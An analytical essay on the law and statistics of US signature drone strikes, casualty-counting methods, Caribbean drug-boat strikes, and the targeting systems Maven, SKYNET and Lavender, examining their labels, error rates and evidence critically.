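In early 2008 President George W. Bush relaxed the rules for strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas. Until then, operators had to confirm that they had found a particular militant leader. According to a New York Times report quoted by Geographical Imaginations (2012), a blog on war and geography, they could now attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaida or Taliban leaders if they judged the risk to civilians low.

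The CIA's deputy director told President Obama that the agency could see many men "associated with terrorist activity" without necessarily knowing who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me," but he let the strikes continue, and in April 2012 he authorised them in Yemen as well.

*New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were senior enough for the United States to have known their identities beforehand. It also cites an American official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes. That suggests the patterns of behaviour did sometimes lead to the right people. But if signature strikes outnumbered personality strikes by more than two to one, the average signature strike killed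 fewer wanted terrorists than the average personality strike. The comparison also leaves out everyone else who died.

In May 2013 Obama tightened the rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", the White House's term for places it treated as war zones. Commanders needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, and the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. The CIA reportedly received an exemption from the threat requirement in Pakistan. In January 2015 the agency attacked a compound there after long surveillance and killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The near-certainty standard did not protect them because the surveillance had not detected that they were inside.

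President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities in March 2017, which freed commanders there from the near-certainty rule. Later that year he replaced Obama's guidance with looser rules. In some countries, these reportedly required near certainty that a strike would not kill women or children, but only "reasonable certainty" that it would not kill civilian men. President Biden tightened the rules again in 2022, and Trump lifted Biden's limits in early 2025.

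The law of war stayed the same throughout. *Targeted Killing and Credibility Signaling* explains that presidents adopted such procedures voluntarily and that a successor can drop them just as freely. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 as of 3 December. AFRICOM gives so little detail that outsiders can't tell how many were signature strikes.

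### Heller's two tests

The United States has never published its signatures. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, assembled about 14 of them from public reports and compared them with international law. UCLA International Institute (2013) summarises a lecture in which he set out two tests that a strike must pass to be lawful. The first is legal and asks whether the person would be a lawful target if they really were doing what the attacker believed. The second concerns evidence and asks whether the attacker had good enough grounds for that belief.

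| Signature | Does it make someone a lawful target? |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Yes, according to Heller |
| Carrying a weapon | No |
| Being in a known al-Qaida compound | Yes, while the compound has a military use |
| Attending a training camp | Depends on the person's role and on what happens afterwards |
| Riding in a truck with armed men in an area al-Qaida controls | No |
| Associating with known militants | No |
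| Being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity | No |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the kind of help |

Heller treats transporting weapons as one of the clearest cases, but the Red Cross guidance on direct participation is narrower. It counts a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position as taking a direct part in hostilities, but not one who drives it from a factory to a port. A drone crew applying this test would therefore need to know where the truck was going.

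Being armed is not enough to identify a man as a fighter, since nearly all men in Yemen carry weapons. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 men in a district are fighters, that all 10 are armed, and that 80 per cent of the other 990 are armed too. Of the 802 armed men, 1.2 per cent are fighters, compared with 1.0 per cent of all men in the district. Armed men may also be allies. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that an American strike in Somalia in September 2016 killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

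A training camp for fighters is a military objective, so an army may bomb it if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Whether the army may attack a trainee on his way home depends on his own status. Under the Red Cross guidance, a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight for it can have a continuous combat function before his first battle. If he leaves after basic training and returns to civilian life, he is a civilian again until the group calls him back. Video of the camp shows that he was there, but not whether he then stayed with the group or returned to civilian life.

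Signatures based on association or on being a man of military age cannot show that someone is targetable, however much video there is, because militants also associate with brothers, neighbours and doctors, and every village has men of military age. Heller called the military-age category an unfortunate remnant of the Vietnam War. Facilitation is harder to assess because the word covers so much. Guiding an armed group, gathering military intelligence for it in enemy territory or bringing it ammunition during fighting can make a person targetable. Giving fighters food or a bed cannot, and neither can recruiting, financing or spreading propaganda, which the Red Cross test also excludes. The Pentagon's broader test might allow an attack on some of these people if their help showed that they belonged to the group.

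Heller predicted on Opinio Juris that both political camps would dislike the results, since some signature strikes are lawful and others may amount to crimes against humanity. He also rejected the American view that the law of war governs every such strike. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law applies, and it would forbid most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits.

### What the drone crew saw

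Even a valid signature is useless if the attacker misreads the scene. Heller argued that confirming membership of an armed group usually requires following someone over time, with the help of intercepted communications and informants. Signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-ranking militants, who seldom attracted that much effort, and took place in areas where the United States had few sources. CNAS (2013), a Washington think tank, also doubted that an observer could tell whether people were working even for a group's support network without several kinds of intelligence collected over a long period.

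One attack in Afghanistan in 2010 is unusually well documented because the US Army investigated it and released a redacted report. Geographical Imaginations describes how the crew of a Predator drone followed two cars and a pick-up truck through Uruzgan province for three hours. The vehicles were several miles from American special forces. The crew described them as a convoy, took cylindrical objects for rifles, counted adolescents as military-aged males and treated praying as a sign of the Taliban. Helicopters then killed at least 23 people, all civilians, including women and children. Despite having plenty of time to look, the crew interpreted each new detail in the light of what it already suspected.

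Personality strikes can fail in the same way, because even when the target is named, the military may still have to infer who is carrying a phone. In September 2010 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban official in Takhar province. The researcher Kate Clark found that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, who was working on a parliamentary election campaign, and that nine other campaign workers had died with him. Clark traced the mistake to mobile phone tracking and social network mapping. A source told her that "we were targeting the telephones". NATO insisted that it had killed the right man.

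### Counting dead men as militants

Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report from the same year that the Obama administration's method of recording who died in a strike "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants". Officials made an exception only if explicit intelligence showed after a man's death that he was innocent. They defended the method as simple logic, arguing that people found in an area of known terrorist activity or with a senior al-Qaida member were probably up to no good.

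According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American and Afghan forces collecting fingerprints and other biometric data in parts of Afghanistan treated every male from 15 to 70 as of fighting age. The reported method reverses the law's presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian, but only when recording the status of people already killed.

Suppose a series of strikes kills 100 people. Sixty are fighters, all men of military age. Of the rest, 25 are civilian men of military age, and 15 are women, children or old men. Intelligence later clears two of the 25 civilian men of being fighters.

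| | Actual deaths | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 60 | 83 |
| Civilian men of military age | 25 | 2 |
| Other civilians | 15 | 15 |
| Civilian share | 40% | 17% |

The method has cut the recorded error rate by more than half without preventing any deaths. Officials choosing the threshold for the next strike would see 83 per cent of the dead recorded as militants, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

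Suppose that a developer uses these records to test two ways of identifying fighters. A perfect system flags only the 60 real fighters, but the records count 23 other men as militants, so the system appears to catch only 72 per cent of them. A crude program that flags all 85 men of military age appears to catch every militant with a precision of 98 per cent, though its real precision is 71 per cent. The developer would choose the crude program, and a model trained on the same records would learn to imitate it. Collecting more strike reports would not help, because each would repeat the same assumption.

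There is no public evidence that anyone trained a targeting model on these reports. The officials also had a reason not to count every unidentified man as a civilian, since that would exaggerate the error rate. Recording such men as "unknown" would avoid either overstating or understating it.

### Official and independent counts

In 2016 the Obama administration reported that its 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. It acknowledged that independent estimates of civilian deaths ran from about 200 to about 900, and attributed part of the gap to intelligence that outsiders lacked. It also denied that it treated all military-aged males near a target as combatants. This denial does not rule out the method described in the New York Times, which presumed that these males were combatants but allowed exceptions.

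The same dispute arose in Somalia. Donald Bolduc, who had commanded American special operations forces in Africa, told Amnesty International in 2019 that the 2017 rule change had allowed men to be targeted based on their age, sex, location and closeness to al-Shabaab, the country's main Islamist armed group. These criteria combine two of the signatures that Heller rejected. AFRICOM denied that his description matched its standards. The Intercept (2019) obtained an AFRICOM document which, together with Bolduc's remarks, suggested that the command might be classifying all military-aged men killed in its strikes as combatants. The document listed 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018, two of which AFRICOM had judged credible.

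For years, AFRICOM's press releases typically stated that a strike had killed no civilians. Hours before Amnesty published its findings, the command added to one release that it knew of reports of civilian deaths and would review them, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 the command was re-examining several attacks in light of evidence from the monitoring group Airwars.

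Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Airwars relies on local reports, often from areas under al-Shabaab's control, where witnesses may be afraid or partisan and researchers can rarely visit. The military has video and intercepts that Airwars never sees. But Airwars also lists between 3,192 and 4,877 militants as reportedly killed. If one in 20 of them was really a civilian man, that would add 160 to 244 civilian deaths and more than double its estimate.

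AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so outsiders no longer have even a disputed official figure to check. Reporters have to reconstruct attacks from local accounts, as The Guardian (2026) did for a series of explosions in the southern Somali town of Jamaame on 15 November 2025.

### Alleged drug boats

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats it suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and, later, the eastern Pacific. Until then it had mainly relied on the Coast Guard to stop such boats, search them and arrest the crews. By 7 December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 248 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

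In October 2025 the administration notified Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people it had killed were "unlawful combatants". It had designated several cartels as terrorist organisations earlier that year, which authorises sanctions and prosecutions but not the killing of members. The law of war applies only if there is sustained armed violence between organised forces. Even then, a person aboard a boat may be targeted only if they belong to the enemy's armed group or take a direct part in hostilities.

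Most of what the military has disclosed concerns the boats. After an attack on 5 December 2026 that killed two people, US Southern Command said that the vessel had been on an established trafficking route and that "confirmed intelligence" showed it was involved in the trade. It called the dead "narco-terrorists". Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) pointed out that the command gave no evidence that the boat carried drugs. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said after a briefing in October 2025 that officials did not think they had to identify the people aboard before attacking, and that they lacked the evidence to try survivors. That month the United States sent two survivors of one strike home to Colombia and Ecuador. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

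The administration argues that drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and that decades of arrests at sea have not stopped the trade. A secret Justice Department opinion reportedly adds that cocaine pays for the cartels' violence against allied governments, which would make the cargo a military target and allow the United States to defend those allies. The intelligence about some boats may well be good, and keeping it secret can protect its sources.

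Critics reply that smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reported continuing doubts about legality after a strike on 30 November. Heller's analysis also counts against the strikes, because financing an armed group does not make a person targetable, and carrying goods that will later be sold to finance one is even further removed from the fighting. The United States takes a broader view than many other states of which objects it may attack, and includes property that sustains an enemy's war effort. But before bombing Islamic State's oil trucks in 2015, its pilots dropped leaflets telling the drivers to run. That precedent supports attacking the cargo after giving the crew a chance to escape.

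The critics have the stronger legal case. On the facts made public, the strikes would fail Heller's legal test even if every boat was carrying cocaine, so better intelligence about the cargo would not make them lawful. The first strike, on 2 September 2025, left two men clinging to the wreckage, and the military killed them with another missile. The White House defended this as necessary to make sure the boat was destroyed, but the law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, whether or not they were combatants before.

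It is unclear whether AI helps choose the boats. In *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, the newsletter writer theiceman suggests that the military may use Maven, its system for combining and analysing surveillance data, and complains that the Pentagon will not say whether it does.

### Airwars' study of early targeting AI

Project Maven began as an effort to use software to find people and vehicles in drone video, which analysts had been watching for hours at a stretch. According to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the military trained its first models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia and introduced the software there in December 2017. Shabibi, writing for Airwars in November 2026, compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

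Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the version of the study that The Intercept published.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (at least 31 of 153), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

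The study has no comparison group, and the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven. The targeting rules for Somalia had also changed nine months earlier. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military was relying more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI. The Intercept acknowledged that other factors contributed and that determining AI's role was "nigh impossible". AI could still have contributed by finding more targets and speeding up decisions, two of Maven's aims.

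The study is more useful for checking the claim that AI made the strikes safer. Palantir, which supplies the Maven system, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Airwars found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm in Somalia. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected objects less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, though these figures may not apply to Somalia.

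Higher detection rates would not have established who was a combatant. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in deciding that the men inside were fighters.

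## SKYNET: finding couriers in Pakistani phone records

Some years before the military trained Maven on drone video, the US National Security Agency (NSA) used a programme called SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for couriers working for al-Qaida's senior leaders. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two sets of slides about the programme, and The Intercept (2015) published them. The slides describe the labels, tests and error rates, so outsiders can check far more of this classifier than of most security systems.

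### Phones, journeys and habits

"Courier" is a narrower category than "terrorist" and differs from "combatant". Under the Red Cross test, a courier may be taking a direct part in hostilities if he carries the order for a particular attack, but not if he carries a leader's letters to relatives, and phone records cannot show what he is carrying.

The NSA obtained call records in bulk from Pakistan's main phone companies, according to the slides on data analysis in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). Such records, known as metadata, show when two phones were in contact and roughly where they were, but not what anyone said. The analysts also had a rough outline of a courier's weekly journey from Waziristan, near the Afghan border, probably to Faisalabad. They used it to look for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and to see whom those people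 called on arrival. They also looked for phones that only received calls or were often switched off, frequent changes of handset or SIM card, overnight trips and visits to airports.

The machine-learning experiment appears in the other presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET*, dated 5 June 2012. The experiment covered about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. For each phone, the analysts had 80 measurements of how its owner used it and where it went. They ignored whether it had ever been in contact with a known suspect, because they wanted to find different people who used phones in similar ways. A courier who had never called anyone the NSA knew about could therefore score highly, but so could someone with no connection to al-Qaida.

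### Seven couriers and a random forest

The NSA's examples of couriers were seven pairings of a phone number with a SIM identity, which may have belonged to fewer than seven men. The slides do not explain how the agency knew that these were couriers' phones.

The analysts first tried averaging the measurements of the known couriers' phones and scoring every other phone by how close it came to that average. This simple method worked badly. With the threshold set so that it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of other phones, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

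A random forest did much better. It consists of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether a phone had connected to more than 50 masts in a month, and the next whether its owner made fewer than three calls a day. Each tree matches a new phone to a small group of training phones with the same answers. If half of that group are couriers' phones, the tree gives the new phone a score of 0.5.

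A single tree tends to fit coincidences in its examples, such as one courier's habit of travelling on Tuesdays. The program therefore builds each tree from a random sample of the training phones and chooses each question from a random selection of the measurements. A phone's final score is the average over all the trees. The trees make different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them out, but it cannot help find a courier who carried no phone.

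### Treating random Pakistanis as "nontargets"

A classifier also needs negative examples. The analysts drew 100,000 phones at random and labelled them all "nontargets". This was an assumption, because nobody investigated the owners.

The decision is reasonable for a rare category. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would include about two of them, and two wrong labels would hardly affect the training. The wrong labels matter more when the analysts count errors, because a hidden courier whom the model correctly flags counts as a false positive. This makes a considerable difference if there are only eight false positives, though little if there are 180.

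The choice of negative examples also affects how good a method looks. In earlier experiments, the averaging method had missed 10 to 20 per cent of couriers and wrongly flagged the same share of other phones. It did "much worse" when the analysts compared the same couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the NSA's closest allies. Those phones were presumably harder to tell apart from the couriers' phones.

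The "nontarget" label caused a further problem because it may have included phones the NSA was already monitoring. The agency calculated that 500 phones chosen at random would include an average of 0.64 monitored phones, or about one in 780. At that rate, the 100,000 "nontargets" would have included about 130 monitored phones, unless the analysts had removed them. Yet when the finished model gave monitored phones high scores, the analysts counted this as a success. A Taliban commander's phone could therefore have been used as a negative example in training and counted as a correct result in the final check.

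### The results

To get more positive examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers in them. They kept only mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report might belong to a courier, but it might also belong to his brother or a shopkeeper he once called. The filter also made the travel proxy part of the labels, since a courier who rarely travelled could no longer become an example.

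| Method | False positive rate with half the couriers missed | Monitored phones in the top 500 | Monitored phones in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with labels from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The analysts measured the false positive rates on 100,000 phones but took the top 500 and top 100 from all 55 million. The extra labels appear to have cut false positives by more than 95 per cent. However, the mean reciprocal rank got slightly worse, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. This measure is the average of one divided by each known courier's rank, so it depends mostly on the couriers at the very top.

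Finding 21 monitored phones persuaded the analysts that they were "on the right track". Chance would have produced fewer than one, so the result is evidence that the model picked out people who interested the NSA, but it is weaker evidence that the model found couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included people supposedly linked to al-Qaida and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have been phones that the analysts had just added to the training data, which the model would score highly. The analysts also cited phones with "courier-like" travel patterns, but a model trained to detect such patterns was bound to find some.

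### From 100,000 phones to 55 million

A false positive rate of 0.18 per cent, or 180 phones in 100,000, gives 99,000 false positives across 55 million phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both reported this figure, but it belongs to the weaker of the two random forests. The stronger one's rate of 0.008 per cent gives 4,400.

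Precision depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides don't estimate. Suppose there were 1,000. Both models miss half, so each finds 500. The first model's precision is then 500 out of 99,500, or 0.5 per cent, and the second's is 500 out of 4,900, or 10 per cent.

| Assumed number of couriers | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
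| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

Al-Qaida's leaders were in hiding and had good reason to use few messengers, so the first row may be closer to the truth than the last. These are also counts of phones rather than people, so someone who swapped SIM cards could appear several times, and a family sharing one phone could appear only once.

The error rates are uncertain because they rest on so few cases. A false positive rate of 0.008 per cent corresponds to just eight phones in the test. Allowing for chance, the number of false positives among 55 million phones could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The estimate for missed couriers is even less certain. Half of seven phones is three or four, and a model that finds four out of seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent.

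### Was the test fair?

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gave the best-known criticism of SKYNET in a 2016 Ars Technica article. He said that the NSA had very few known terrorists to train the model on, and that if it had tested the model on the same records it used for training, its assessment of the model was "completely bullsh*t". Nextgov reported that the agency did not appear to have tested SKYNET on new data.

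Ball's remark was conditional, and the slides show that the condition did not hold for the couriers. The analysts trained the model on six of the seven phones, checked how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated this until each phone had been held out once. This method, called leave-one-out cross-validation, is a standard way to test a model when examples are scarce.

The analysts may have used the same 100,000 random phones for training and testing; the slides do not show whether they did. If so, the real false positive rate could be much higher than 0.18 per cent, because a random forest can come close to memorising its training examples and would seldom flag a phone it had learned to treat as a nontarget. The NSA had records for 55 million phones and could easily have set aside a fresh sample, but there is no public evidence that it did.

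Holding out each courier still leaves other problems. If two of the seven phones belonged to the same man, or to two men who travelled together, the model would have trained on a near-copy of the phone it was supposed to find. The analysts also compared six versions of their methods on the same seven couriers and highlighted the best, which tends to overstate how well the best one works. The NSA had already found all seven by other means, so the test could not measure how well the model would find couriers with different habits.

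Ball's comments to SC Magazine are more convincing. Ball called the random forest a good algorithm but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate, which seems about right. The test was better than the headlines suggested, but seven phones are too few to give an error rate that anyone should rely on for a whole country.

### Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts illustrated their results with the phone that scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Their slide gave his terrorist watch list number and described him as a member of al-Qaida and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera.

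Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, and received several of bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast. One arrived in an envelope at the office gate, and a man with a half-covered face handed him another. The Intercept also cited letters from bin Laden's house indicating that al-Qaida members treated Zaidan as a journalist they felt comfortable with. Bin Laden discussed how to influence a documentary Zaidan was making, and worried that the Americans might be following Zaidan to meetings.

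The score could distinguish Zaidan from millions of people who stayed near home and used their phones in ordinary ways, but not a reporter who travelled to receive al-Qaida's messages from a courier who carried them. Both might visit the same cities, stay overnight and be careful with their phones. The Committee to Protect Journalists made the same point when it condemned the surveillance, noting that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview militants (CPJ, 2015). More phone data would not have helped much, because the difference lay in why Zaidan travelled and what he did with the tapes.

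SKYNET probably didn't put Zaidan on the watch list, since he already had a number there. The slides give no evidence for the listing. If officials had listed him because of his contacts with militants, the high score did not independently confirm their suspicion, because his reporting trips would explain both the listing and the score. The analysts still presented him as an example of what the programme could find.

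In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan pointed out that he had published every interview and that Western journalists had met bin Laden without attracting the same suspicion. He feared that someone might now kill him and let the United States take the blame. Al Jazeera moved him from Islamabad to its headquarters in Qatar, according to Courthouse News.

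Jordan Daily reported that Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in August 2025, and described him as long associated with Islamist circles. *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch* (Eyon, 2026) reported that he still held the post a year later. Sympathy for Islamists does not make someone a member of al-Qaida, and neither sympathy nor membership would make him a courier, though some readers may see these reports as support for the old label.

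### Did SKYNET kill thousands of people?

The headline of the Ars Technica article that quoted Ball suggested that the programme might be killing thousands of innocent people. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the article's reasoning that drone strikes had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004, that the US government had classified most of them as extremists, and that they might have been innocent. Dwyer and O'Grady, introducing an academic discussion of a book on algorithms, still describe SKYNET as detecting anomalies for "kill lists".

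A high SKYNET score could have contributed to a drone strike if it led the NSA to monitor a phone and the monitoring later revealed the owner's location. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata." Statewatch's *USA* quotes a report that electronic surveillance, rather than human sources, was the main way of locating people for drone strikes.

But nobody has publicly linked a SKYNET score to a strike. The death toll includes strikes from 2004 onward, while the analysts called their results preliminary in 2012, two years after strikes in Pakistan peaked. The weaker model would have wrongly flagged 99,000 phones, at least 25 times the number of people killed in the whole campaign, so the government was clearly not attacking everyone who scored above that threshold. Killing a courier on sight would also have defeated much of the purpose of finding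 one, since couriers can be followed to the people they work for, as the CIA did when it tracked one to bin Laden's house.

Zaidan sued the US government, alleging that his SKYNET score had put him on a list of people it could kill. In 2018 a federal judge in Washington dismissed his part of the case. The judge noted that Zaidan had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been targeted in a strike, and considered the connection speculative. His co-plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, based his claim on five narrow escapes from explosions in Syria rather than on SKYNET. An appeals court dismissed that claim too because it found no facts to establish that the missiles were American or aimed at Kareem (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

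The government keeps its target lists secret and the NSA declined to say how it used SKYNET's results, so these rulings are not evidence that the programme never contributed to a death. But the only support for the claim of thousands of deaths is that both the programme and the strikes existed.

### Using a ranking to choose whom to investigate

The slides suggest a more modest use. They describe a "human in the loop" who would examine the travel reports, add information and set priorities. ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) lists "analytic triage" as the last of the programme's three processes. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely to advise human analysts than to make final decisions, though he said this was partly a hope.

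For that purpose, a precision of 10 per cent could be very good. Assuming there are 1,000 couriers, only one phone in 55,000 belongs to a courier, so a phone flagged by the better model would be more than 5,000 times as likely to belong to one as a phone picked at random. By the rule for setting thresholds, checking every flagged phone is worthwhile if missing a courier does more than about nine times the harm of investigating an innocent person. An intelligence agency could easily believe that if an investigation means an analyst spending an hour with a map. To justify attacking everyone on the same list, an army would have to believe that missing a courier does more than about nine times the harm of killing an innocent person.

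Even an investigation can harm people, because agencies may listen to their calls, search them at airports or add their names to a database that other agencies use. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) describes software that works on a similar principle to screen air passengers in the European Union. It cites an estimate that the software would produce 500,000 false positives a year even at 99.9 per cent accuracy. EU law requires a person to check each match, but the paper points out that false positives can get past this check and that the EU's top court never defined a true positive.

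To correct a score, a reviewer needs information that the model lacked and must know what would clear the person. The NSA already had the most important fact in Zaidan's case, his employer. Its analysts listed it on the same slide as his alleged membership of al-Qaida and still presented him as a successful result.

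## Lavender: rating people in Gaza as militants

Six Israeli intelligence officers have said that their army bombed men in their homes in Gaza because a program called Lavender had rated the men as likely militants. SKYNET's scores, by contrast, have no proven link to any strike. The officers, who served in the war that began with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, described Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) used the same six accounts, so the two reports do not corroborate each other. The Israeli military denies most of what the officers said.

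Hamas had governed Gaza since 2007. It ran ministries, a police force and rescue services as well as a military wing, so it matters whether the army used "Hamas operative" to mean only members of the military wing or also people who worked for the other bodies.

### The system the officers described

Before October 2023, the army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. An officer had to gather evidence that the man belonged to the military wing and find out where he lived and when he was home. After the attack, the army made every member of the military wing a human target, regardless of rank. A senior officer called B. told +972 Magazine that the army had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it needed a way to find tens of thousands of people it did not know.

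The positive examples were known members of the military wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender compared most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with them and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The officers did not list the features it used. The best available guide is a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender, and its examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

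Human Rights Watch (2024) worked out the probable technique from a lecture that the unit's head of data science gave in February 2023. Positive-unlabelled learning is a method for developers who have some confirmed members of a category but no confirmed non-members. In its simplest version, the program first estimates s, the chance that a person with certain features is already on the list of known members. If the army knows a share c of all members, and those it knows are a random sample of the rest, then

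chance of being a member = s / c.

Suppose the army knows a quarter of all members. If 20 in every 100 people with a certain pattern of phone use are on its list, about 80 in every 100 are really members. The formula fails when the known members differ from the unknown ones. B.'s explanation suggests that they did, because the army had concentrated on senior men and was now looking for junior ones. Nobody outside the army knows whether it used this version, or whether a Lavender score of 80 meant a probability of 80 per cent.

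About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged it right about 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Four of the officers said Lavender marked some 37,000 people at one stage. B. spent about 20 seconds on each, checking that the target was a man, because the army believed the military wings had no women. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man came home. Two officers said the rules let them kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. For these strikes, the army usually dropped unguided bombs, which brought down the whole house.

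The army did not bomb everyone it marked, and the officers disagree about how long it targeted people this way. One said mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's lists some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. No one has published a count of the people the army killed because of their scores.

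### The military's denial

In its reply to The Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It gave a longer account in a statement last updated on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024).

| | Officers' account | Military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores nearly everyone in Gaza | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
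| What it produces | Up to 37,000 potential targets | Information on operatives, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target is male | An analyst's independent examination, then an intelligence officer's approval |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed allowance for each junior militant | A separate assessment for each strike |
| Attacks on homes | The first option, because homes were easy to find | No policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

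The strongest evidence against the denial comes from the 2023 lecture rather than from the six officers. Months before the war, a serving officer described in that lecture a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The lecture makes it hard to accept that the army had never tried to predict who was a militant. It does not show how officers used the predictions in October 2023, and the lecturer said that people made the final decisions.

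The only public evidence for the 20-second check and the sweeping approval is the testimony of anonymous officers. Their accounts are detailed, and some of the officers defended the system, so it is less likely that they invented the story to discredit it. The military's statements mainly set out its regulations, so both descriptions could be accurate if officers under pressure did not follow the rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

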